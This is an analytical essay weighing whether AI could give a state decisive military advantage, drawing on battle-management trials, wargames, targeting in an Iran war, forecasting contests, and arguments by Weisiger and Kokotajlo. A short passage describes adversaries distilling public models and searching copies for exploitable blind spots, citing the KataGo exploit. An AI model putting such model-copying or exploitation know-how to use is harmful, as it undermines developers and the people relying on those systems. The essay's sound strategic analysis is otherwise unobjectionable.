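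In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley rates the software about as accurate as the human crews. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than any commander could compare.

DASH 3 posed more complex problems, such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool took less than a minute and that 97 percent of its plans were both tactically valid and viable, meaning they could work with the fuel and forces available. Human crews typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met both standards.

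Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, point out that the 97 percent came from a single company, which had cleaned and organised the data before running its software. The comparison was also between the best result from seven teams and typical human performance. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people had to announce closed airfields and delays by hand. A staff also does not need every plan to work. If a human crew wrote three plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, at least one would be viable 86 percent of the time, though the crew would still have to identify it.

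The published scores measure whether a force could carry out a plan, not whether the plan would beat an enemy who was also planning. DASH is therefore good evidence that AI can save staff time and reduce routine errors, but it provides little evidence about generalship. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer make the stronger claim that small staffs with AI agents produce better options faster than large traditional ones. The Pentagon's AI office supported their work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the armed forces, so an independent test would be more convincing.

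### Officers advised by a language model

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two US Army exercises from July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In a wargame set in the Pacific, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. Half an hour into the game, the players noticed the problem, but one still deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

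In the other exercise, student strategists drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and nobody noticed the omission until the lead facilitator did.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models, because of how they are designed, cannot reason about situations without precedent in their training data. Their evidence is two anecdotes about a model from 2024, which cannot establish that, and later models have done much better in at least one field. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from checking the proofs in his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years. However, officers cannot check a war plan the way a computer can check a proof. They may also defer more to software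 as models improve, because people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals to help find targets. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day. The Air Force's goal is 1,000 an hour. Arquilla calculates that 500 a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each target, but this assumes that one team handles them one at a time, and several teams working in parallel would have longer.

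On the first day of the campaign, an air strike on an Iranian school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Arquilla reports that the strike was blamed on targeting data from before the school opened a decade ago. People approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images. Faster analysis could not correct old data, and the pace of the campaign left less time to notice the error.

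Arquilla judges that AI-aided air power failed in Iran. It did not produce the political result the United States wanted, but Maven's task was to find targets, not to choose the war's aims. According to *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026), one human error in strategy was President Trump's certainty that Iran's rulers would fall too quickly to block shipping through Hormuz. The war is evidence that fast targeting cannot rescue a poor strategy, but it did not test what would happen if a government followed better strategic advice from an AI.

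### Forecasting against the best humans

Forecasting contests come closer to measuring judgement. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The figures in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
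|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on another benchmark about superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction.

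These results are evidence that AI matches excellent human forecasters, but not that its judgement is better. An army could still benefit, because it has few people that good, and software can answer thousands of questions a day. But a general staff's questions are harder in one respect, because an enemy tries to deceive it and reacts to what it does. Metaculus gives the number of cars that Tesla would deliver in a quarter as a typical question from the spring contest, and Tesla was not trying to deceive the bots. Brenner adds that governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain. If a defender correctly predicts an attack in the north and moves its reserves there, the enemy may attack somewhere else.

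### Weisiger's argument

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger considers a much stronger system than any in these tests, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that makes better and faster decisions than people. He accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages but doubts that it would bring easy victories over another great power, even leaving aside nuclear deterrence.

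His argument has four premises:

- Competent opponents make themselves hard to predict.
- The best available plan for outwitting them is still a gamble.
- No amount of intelligence can reason away a well-prepared defence.
- Every successful innovation provokes countermeasures.

If all four are true, a competent opponent usually survives the opening of the war, and replacement and production then matter as much as they did before AI.

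### Unpredictable opponents and small advantages

Weisiger expects opponents to use mixed strategies, so that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. This is true in the game of north and south, where a defender who chooses by coin toss does equally well against any attacker. The best objection is that real commanders play much worse than this, because randomising well requires knowing all their options and the right probability for each. That is easy with two routes but extremely hard in a campaign.

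Poker is a better comparison than a coin toss, because players hide their cards and have to vary their bets. In 2017 Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The professionals knew they had to be unpredictable, but they could not calculate the best mix of bets as well as the program.

A general makes far fewer comparable decisions than that, but small advantages can still add up. Suppose both sides start with 1,000 units and receive 100 new ones a month, and the side with AI loses as many units in each failure as it destroys in each success. If that side succeeds more often than it fails and loses 100 units a month, its opponent loses more than 100 a month and shrinks while the side with AI stays at 1,000.

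| AI side's chance of success in each decision | Chance of winning most of 25 decisions | Exchange ratio | Months until the opponent has no units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 69% | 1.22:1 | 45 |
| 0.62 | 89% | 1.63:1 | 16 |
| 0.70 | 98% | 2.33:1 | 7.5 |

The table treats the decisions as independent and equally important, which suits supply convoys and air patrols better than the choice of which country to attack. A small advantage in judgement is enough to beat an equal force that never improves, but at 0.55 this takes nearly four years. Russia and Ukraine needed about a year to catch up with each other's new drones. An opponent that quick would probably catch up before the smallest advantage in the table won the war, but the largest might win it within that time.

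Weisiger also warns that an AGI might have blind spots, especially when an army first uses it. A system can be far better than people on average and still have a serious blind spot. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional, with a tactic that another program had found by playing against a copy of KataGo. An army could make such a weakness harder to exploit by keeping its models secret and testing them for weaknesses itself, but a tactic that worked even once in a major battle could cause heavy losses.

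### Gambles and prepared defences

Weisiger's main example of a gamble is the German attack on France in 1940. If Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they might have cut off the German army. He argues that an AGI could have found the best gamble available to Germany, but that it would still have been a gamble.

Responding to a similar argument, a commenter on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* says that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A general can do this by keeping a strong reserve or by preparing several attacks and choosing among them at the last moment. Colonel John Ohlund, who helped lead the DASH experiments, described using AI in this way, with software that explores many plans and keeps options open as the situation changes.

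A plan that works whatever the enemy does suits a side that wants to avoid disaster. Gamelin, for example, would have been much safer in 1940 with a reserve near Reims. Such plans are less helpful to a side that wants a quick victory over an equal opponent, because few attacks succeed against every possible defence. The AI would improve an attack's odds of success and reduce the losses if it failed, which may be enough to make more attacks worthwhile.

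Weisiger argues that the methods Biddle calls the modern system inflict extremely heavy losses on a force trying to break through prepared defences. An AGI might find the route with the fewest losses, but a breakthrough there would "still be far from free."

An attacker need not fight where the defence is well prepared. Ukraine advanced quickly into Kursk in 2024 because the border defences there were thin. An AI could also weaken a defence by deceiving the enemy about where to send its reserves. In the invented example of an attack through 12 kilometres of trenches, the attackers met 16 fresh divisions. If deception had kept half of them elsewhere, the attackers would have met eight, which would have helped as much as moving twice as fast. In 1944, the Allies used phantom armies to help keep German divisions away from Normandy.

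Defenders can use AI too, and Weisiger expects this to make well-supplied positions even harder to take. Defenders also have the simpler task, since they can succeed by noticing the attack in time, while the attacker has to hide thousands of vehicles and then get them through.

Weisiger thinks an AGI would have its best chance of greatly outperforming people in cyberwar, where it might be far better at finding software flaws. He doubts that it could disable a whole country, partly because critical systems can be kept off outside networks. But the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear site, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. In a January 2026 RAND report, Burdette and colleagues suggest that AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers, by writing code with fewer flaws.

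### Whether speed can outrun countermeasures

Weisiger's last premise has the most evidence from recent fighting. He points out that in Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to jammers, nets and other defences. Equal armies would also have so much firepower that no weapon would survive for long. An army run by an AGI would therefore need constant replacements for its drones and sensors, and the output of its factories would limit what its intelligence could achieve.

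Countermeasures take time, so a fast enough AI might win before they take effect. The proportion of time AI saves by planning faster depends on how long the plan takes to carry out. The best DASH 3 tool cut planning time by about 18 minutes. If aircraft already in the air need ten minutes to act on a new plan, that shortens the cycle of planning and action by 62 percent, from 29 minutes to 11. If a division needs two days to reach its new position, saving 18 minutes shortens the cycle by 0.6 percent.

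AI would save much more time on operations that human staffs take weeks to plan, though DASH did not test any. Faster planning would not make the trucks and trains move any faster, however, which suggests that superior speed could be decisive in air, missile and cyber battles well before it is decisive on the ground. Weisiger adds that many benefits of speed do not require an AGI, so an opponent with more ordinary AI would have them too.

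This premise is less secure than it looks because the AI can also adapt. After an enemy finds a counter, the AI may devise a response sooner than a human staff would. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that armies should aim for systems of people and machines that adapt better than the enemy's. Some adaptations need only new software or tactics, which an AI might produce in hours. Others need new hardware. For example, no change to a jammer's software could stop Russia's fibre-optic drones. An AI might have helped Ukraine to design its own fibre-optic drones sooner, but the cable would still have had to be manufactured.

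A side that adapts faster than its enemy can hold an advantage for longer than any single weapon would provide, because the enemy always faces a problem it has not solved yet. Weisiger's premise rules out a permanent advantage from one innovation, but not a series of short advantages from successive innovations. Whether such a series wins the war depends on how much the side gains from each advantage before the enemy catches up.

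### Hiding from a better finder

Better judgement is worth more to a commander who knows where the enemy is. The RAND paper argues that AI may help forces hide more than it helps their enemies find them. ScienceBlog describes the paper's idea of "fog of war machines", software that would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. An earlier article in War on the Rocks says that an army could also insert signs of fakery into its genuine signals, so that the enemy's detectors reject them.

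Suppose 20 missile launchers stand among 180 decoys. The enemy's software flags 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys as launchers, which is 18 of each, so half of the missiles fired at flagged targets hit decoys. If better decoys are flagged 30 percent of the time, the software flags 54 decoys along with the 18 launchers, and only a quarter of the missiles hit launchers.

The finder can respond by comparing data from several kinds of sensor, or by watching for hours to see which launchers receive fuel and food. It can also fire at everything if its weapons cost less than the decoys. RAND's claim therefore depends on the prices of weapons and decoys as well as on algorithms, and it is a prediction, not a finding from combat. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that American officials also expect AI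 to make the information environment less transparent.

The little experimental evidence available favors the side that is hiding. In early tests of a program called RAID, the enemy team attempted nine feints. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports that the software identified four of them and the human staff three, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both missed more than half, even though the experiment included no hidden forces. However, the software is long out of date, and nine feints is a very small sample.

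### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

RAND also gives a mathematical reason for its view. It says that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, so no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. No NP-hard problem has such a method unless P equals NP, which remains an open question.

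Researchers often assumed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, and states that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) to solve it with n variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The running time of its algorithm, according to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial multiplied by

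2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

This exponent grows more slowly than n, so NP-hardness is no longer a reason to expect fully exponential running time.

The discovery has no practical use for a general staff. If the constant hidden by the big-O notation is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 variables is 65,536, the same as for trying every combination. The exponent falls to three-quarters of the number of variables only at about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ variables. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method the best practical solvers already use.

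A bigger problem for RAND's argument is that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Engineers often solve large NP-hard problems that arise in practice, and a commander needs only a picture that is good enough to act on. Planning a deception can also be a hard optimisation problem, so the argument holds only if the hider can create cases that are hard for the finder without solving equally hard ones itself.

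RAND's stronger argument, which does not depend on complexity theory, is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Brenner gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. Before the crisis, the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union had never done anything like placing offensive missiles on the island, and wrongly concluded that there were none. A better analyst might have been less confident or asked for more flights, but would still have had no photographs of the missiles to analyse.

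### Command and judgement as targets

Missing information also affects how an army should use AI. The RAND paper predicts that even with brilliant AI, armies will keep mission command, in which senior commanders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, so intellect alone does not remove the need for both to make decisions.

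Better communications could reduce this difference by sending everything the front-line units see to one AI. But an enemy would have good reason to jam those links, as both armies do in Ukraine. Putting capable AI in each unit would be safer, because a unit that lost contact could still plan well with what it knew. Richards and Arrington write that AI allows smaller headquarters staffs, which are easier to hide, but that a small staff may not cope if the network fails or a key officer dies.

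Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), argue that reliance on AI gives the enemy new things to attack. They separate prediction, which is filling in missing information, from judgement, which is deciding what outcomes matter and how to act on a prediction. As machines make prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them, and this also makes them more attractive targets.

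An enemy can attack data by planting false signals, corrupting databases or destroying sensors. The school in Iran shows that bad data can cause harm even when nobody has tampered with them. A system that predicts the result of every possible strike still needs someone to judge which results are acceptable. An enemy can attack that judgement too by making a commander's goals conflict, for example by placing launchers among civilians, or by encouraging disputes among allies about what they are fighting for.

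Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to involve uncertainty, organisational friction and controversy instead of rapid robotic victories. Their argument is strongest for systems that only predict. Newer models can also draft plans and weigh competing goals, which is part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement. But this gives the enemy a reason to manipulate a model's goals as well as its data, and a government would still have to decide what to fight for.

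### AI on one side and on both

An army has the best prospects if it alone has superior AI. Its opponent will have exploitable habits, make avoidable mistakes and adapt at human speed. Armies that won quickly in the past did so under these conditions, and a large enough advantage might end the war before the opponent could recover.

Such an advantage may not last long. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy the public models on which American military systems depend, without breaking into the systems themselves. They can do this by distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. An adversary with a close copy could also search it for blind spots, as the program that beat KataGo did. China has strong reasons to try, since integrating AI into its armed forces is a top priority for Xi Jinping, according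 to RAND (2026).

A military that copies a rival's AI model still needs sensors, secure networks, military data and officers who know when to distrust the model. According to the RAND paper, using AI well will be as much an organisational challenge as a technical one, and the advantage may go to whichever side manages the transition best. A near-peer could therefore have an equally good model and still use it badly for years.

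If both sides use good AI, each should have fewer weaknesses for the other to exploit. In the earlier calculation, an AI that succeeded in 62 percent of decisions defeated an equal force in about 16 months. If the opponent's AI reduced that rate to 51 percent, the same war would take about 20 years, and small differences in production would matter far more than the remaining difference in judgement.

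The gap might not close that far. A strong chess program consistently beats a weaker one, even when the weaker one could beat any human. But the best programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments begin games with unbalanced openings. War has no rule that ends a stalemate, and the two sides rarely start equal, so two excellent planners might fight until one side's forces were exhausted or its factories could no longer supply them.

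Human leaders could also ignore good advice. Brenner's example is Israel's failure to foresee the Egyptian attack of 1973. An AI might have given a clearer warning, but someone with the authority to mobilise the army would still have had to believe it. If both sides had similar AI, a government willing to change its mind might be the more valuable advantage.

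## Whether an AI lead in research and production would be decisive

An army that plans better still fights with the weapons and factories it has. AI could change those too, by speeding up weapons research and manufacturing until one state's forces were decades ahead of its rival's. In the extreme case the leader would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage and could dominate the world. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

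- A lead of several decades in military technology beats any number of older weapons.
- AI could compress decades of progress into months or a few years.
- The leader could stay ahead for that long.
- The leader could turn its lead into fielded forces before its rivals caught up.

An advantage of this kind might be possible in principle but out of reach for any state in the next few years. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that people who want the United States to race for such AI seldom argue separately that the advantage is possible and that a state could gain it soon.

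### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI developed gradually. He assumed, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter aircraft that met opponents 30 years older would be limited only by the ammunition they could carry. If a 30-year lead was decisive at the industrial pace, then when progress runs s times faster the equivalent lead is

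L = 30/s years

That is 3 years at ten times the pace and 0.3 years (less than four months) at a hundred times. Kokotajlo thought leads of this length were fairly common in technology. He put the chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world, whether or not it used that ability, at 30 percent or more.

Limited ammunition weakens the first premise. If 100 advanced fighters carry eight missiles each and never miss, they shoot down 800 aircraft and then have to land. An enemy that started with 2,000 aircraft still has 1,200, and some of them may attack the airfields. A 30-year lead therefore beats a large number of older weapons only if the leader also has a sizeable force. No state has ever had such a lead over a near-peer, so the evidence comes from colonial wars and thought experiments.

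### Objections about trade and supply

In one example, Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 sent back to fight the world of 1910. A commenter replied that its armed forces would soon stop working, because Germany in 1939 depended on imports, including Soviet goods that tsarist Russia could not have supplied, and the industries of 1910 produced too little fuel and steel to replace them. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could conquer western Europe before its economy failed, or reorganise the economy within a year or two. The commenter did not think German stocks of fuel and munitions would last that long, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

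The same problem could affect AI-designed weapons. A company far ahead in software still buys its chips, metals and machine tools from firms that are not ahead, so it might have plans for weapons that nobody can yet make.

Christiano made a related objection that companies get access to one another's private inventions by paying for them, so a project that hoards its discoveries earns less, buys less computing power and falls behind. But he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and expected this to take less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo quotes this concession in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. It matters more for military rivalry than the objection does, because a government can pay for secret research out of taxes and does not have to sell the results.

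The commenter's other example was Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons there in 2001 dated from the war with the Soviet Union, so the American invasion came close to testing a 30-year gap, and it ended in political defeat. Mateusz adds Vietnam and Iraq. But in Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces quickly drove the existing governments from power and then failed to establish the order they wanted. These cases are good evidence that a technological lead does not let a state run another country with a level of casualties and spending it will accept, but much weaker evidence about whether the lead would defeat the other country's army.

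### The mistake Kokotajlo acknowledged

Kokotajlo withdrew one step of the argument in a review written more than a year after the original post. He had claimed that a project 0.3 to 3 years ahead had a reasonable chance of keeping that lead for a few years while progress accelerated, and that the lead was more likely to grow than to shrink. He later realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

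Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 new ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and needs 0.3 years to find 90. The formula requires a three-year lead at ten times the pace, and for that the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to cars joining a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other and both accelerate equally, the distance between them grows but the first stays three seconds ahead. The same happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If most new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time becomes much shorter.

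Whether the leader can reach 900 secret ideas depends on how much of the research it does itself. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas and takes the other 90 percent from public research. If we also assume that the rival relies entirely on public research, then that research supplies 300 ideas a year at ten times the industrial pace and 3,000 a year at a hundred times. The leader needs 900 secret ideas in both cases, because 3 years at 300 a year and 0.3 years at 3,000 a year both come to 900.

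| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself | Time to go from 90 to 900 secret ideas, at 10 times the pace | At 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30 percent | 6.3 years | 8 months |

The revised argument can therefore still succeed only if progress is extremely fast or the leader is responsible for a large share of it, and if nobody leaks or steals the ideas in the meantime. Kokotajlo suspects that a corporation with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a period of several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

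He stands by the other disputed steps, which are that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that such leads are reasonably common. But he calls the original argument wrong, and in a comment below the review he says the correction comes close to reversing his conclusion, because a lead automatically shrinks to the extent that many projects share in the progress.

### How much AI could speed up weapons research

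*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that boat's service.

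The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say nobody has a sound way to forecast the real figure. Microsoft's chief executive has set the goal of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science, if researchers keep using incorrect theories for longer because those theories yield good predictions.

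Physical work also limits how much AI can speed up weapons development. China's J-20 fighter took about twenty years to develop. Doing this ten times as fast would mean finishing everything in two years, including building prototypes, testing them and correcting their faults. If that prototype work took half of the twenty years, development would still take ten years even if AI made the rest instantaneous. AI may replace some tests with simulations, but an air force would then have to trust a simulation of an aircraft unlike any it had flown.

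Advances in software and mathematics face fewer such limits because they can be put to use almost at once. Pruet and colleagues list codebreaking among the advances that could disturb deterrence, since an enemy that could break a state's ciphers could send it false messages in a crisis. In February 2026 they still considered it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of that importance.

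In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Both companies now plan to move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned. A government that alone found such a weakness and kept it secret might read a rival's messages until the rival changed its ciphers. Here, however, two competitors made similar discoveries at about the same time, and a countermeasure already existed. Both companies are American, so the timing is weak evidence of how long a Chinese developer would need.

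### The gap between American and Chinese developers

Most current estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, calculated that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026.

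It is less clear whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible gap of up to nine months. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, notes that no Chinese model is in the top ten of one prominent ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth before the organisation behind the ranking made its tests harder in October. 祁 thinks the new tests are a better guide because they include more long and difficult engineering tasks.

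The gap may also vary by use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that an earlier version, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks, where a lead could have direct military uses. All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but developers in both countries also have unreleased models.

Kokotajlo's formula gives the speed at which each gap would equal 30 years of progress at the industrial pace.

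| Gap between the leader and its rival | Speed-up that makes it worth 30 years |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 90 times |
| 7 months | 51 times |
| 9 months | 40 times |
| 14 months | 26 times |

Every figure lies within the range of 10 to 100 that Kokotajlo assumed, so even today's small gaps might be decisive if progress became fast enough. But this holds only if the gap stays the same number of months while research accelerates, an assumption he withdrew.

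Ideas also spread quickly between laboratories. Kyle Dotterrer, an American army officer and research scientist, argues in a Modern War Institute article that AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine states have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can control it. AI chips are commercial products, and developers have published many of their main methods. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, programmers outside the company produced improved versions within weeks.

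Anyone can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Dotterrer puts the best of them three months behind the leading models, while Epoch AI calculates an average gap of four months since January 2026. According to 祁, American companies are now trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading, which forces their competitors to rely more on their own data, computing power and training methods. If the American companies succeed, past gaps will not be a reliable guide to future ones.

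### How an economic lead could compound

A country that leads in AI does not need to rely on secrecy if its lead helps it advance further. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a modelling study, describes three ways this could happen. Better AI could speed up AI research. Wide use could generate data that improves the models, which leads to wider use. Or the country could invest its income from AI in more computing power and earn still more. This last process can continue even when the rival has equally good models, as long as the leader earns enough to build computing centres faster than its rival.

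The study ran 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower under different assumptions. It counted an advantage as decisive once the leader's income from AI was 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40 and 60 percent of the simulations reached that point. In 96 percent of those, AI was speeding up its own development, and only 82 simulations reached it through accumulation alone. The median time was about ten years with self-accelerating research and 14.5 years without it, though some simulations took as little as three years.

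The 40 to 60 percent figure is not a probability, because nobody knows which of the assumptions are realistic. The model also leaves out allies and other countries, and it covers income, not military power. Its threshold of 100 times greater income is probably too strict for a war of attrition. By Harrison's estimate, the Allies won the Second World War with two to three times the Axis's output, so a leader with a similar margin would already have a large advantage.

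The simulations also modeled a follower that restricts the leader's research and access to computing power. Restrictions that began after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's prevented more than 90 percent of the decisive outcomes that came from accumulation, but only 12 percent of those that came from self-accelerating research. Weak restrictions imposed early worked better than strong ones imposed late. A follower may therefore act before the lead has any military effect, when it cannot tell whether accumulation or self-accelerating research is under way.

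A state that is behind in AI might also use force. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, such a state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If it expects an abrupt jump that would leave it defenceless, it has a stronger reason to attack the leader's AI programme first. The belief that a lead is about to become decisive could therefore start the war that the leader hoped to avoid.

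### From better models to fielded forces

Armed forces take much longer to use a new AI model than developers take to copy it. The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that a gap of a few months is militarily meaningless because armies need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

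Some of the delay comes from secure networks, training, and older equipment not built to work with AI. Dotterrer points out that a ship or forward base also needs models small enough to run on its own hardware, because an enemy will try to cut its links to distant computers. Specialists are also hard to keep. Officers whom the US Army trains in AI are promoted less often than their peers, partly because the training takes up years when they would normally hold the posts needed for advancement.

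However, a delay that affects both armies equally leaves the lead unchanged. If each needs three years to field a new system, the army that gets the model seven months earlier also fields the system seven months earlier. The lead disappears only if the follower fields its system faster. If the follower needs two years and the leader needs three, the follower will be ready five months before the leader, despite getting the model seven months later.

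Dotterrer thinks China has organised its institutions to move civilian technology into military use quickly. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their release. Neither point establishes how long either military takes to adopt new technology in practice, and that time may matter more than the well-measured gap between the two countries' models.

Manufacturing adds a further delay. At the current rate of production, a lead of seven months would yield about 350 Patriot interceptors, enough for nine to 13 days at the rate American forces fired them in the war with Iran. AI would have to raise output many times over to make a large stock of any comparable weapon possible in that time. Pruet and colleagues cite economic modelling by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, assuming that AGI requires 2,500 times more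 computing power than the largest model so far. Doubling Patriot output would still yield only about 700 interceptors in seven months.

The country with the best AI models may not lead in production. According to Dotterrer, the United States has about ten times as many data centres as China, and its largest technology companies spend about five times as much on them as their Chinese counterparts. But China can generate more than twice as much electricity and is adding capacity 15 times as fast. It also builds far more ships. If AI-designed weapons spread as quickly as AI models do, China might outproduce the country that invented them.

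### What a disarming strike would need

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to making an AI lead decisive, because a state that is losing every conventional battle can still destroy its enemy's cities. To remove that threat, the state with the AI lead would need a disarming strike, a first attack that destroys its opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them.

Missiles in silos are the easiest targets because they never move, while missiles on trucks are much harder to hit. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could go anywhere the roads allow within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, covering the whole circle would take at least 44 warheads. The attacker must therefore follow every truck continuously and correct the missiles'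 aim in flight, or fire from much closer. Submarines at sea are harder still, because the attacker first has to find them.

The strike also has to reach all of these targets before the enemy's leaders detect it and launch. Missile defences would then have to stop anything fired by the targets that survived. Suppose the enemy has 300 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance, for each one, of either destroying it or intercepting what it fires.

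| Chance of dealing with each launcher | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 3 | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.3 | 74 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.03 | 97 percent |

A strike that destroyed 99 percent of the launchers, with defences that stopped nine-tenths of the remaining missiles, would still fail about a quarter of the time. Real failures would also come in groups, because a single Columbia-class submarine will carry 16 missiles, and one boat that the attacker missed could destroy many cities.

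Weisiger argues that no rational leader would attempt such a strike, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and because one successful attack could do intolerable damage. The table supports his argument, since even the most favourable row leaves a 3 percent risk of losing at least one city. An attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, yet it would have to work the first time against an enemy trying to survive it. In 1949, General LeMay's crews failed in a practice attack on an American city.

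Weisiger adds that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might be of limited use. Nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against states without nuclear weapons, and the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin. A monopoly backed by a large arsenal and overwhelming conventional forces would be more powerful than the American one, but no state has had that combination.

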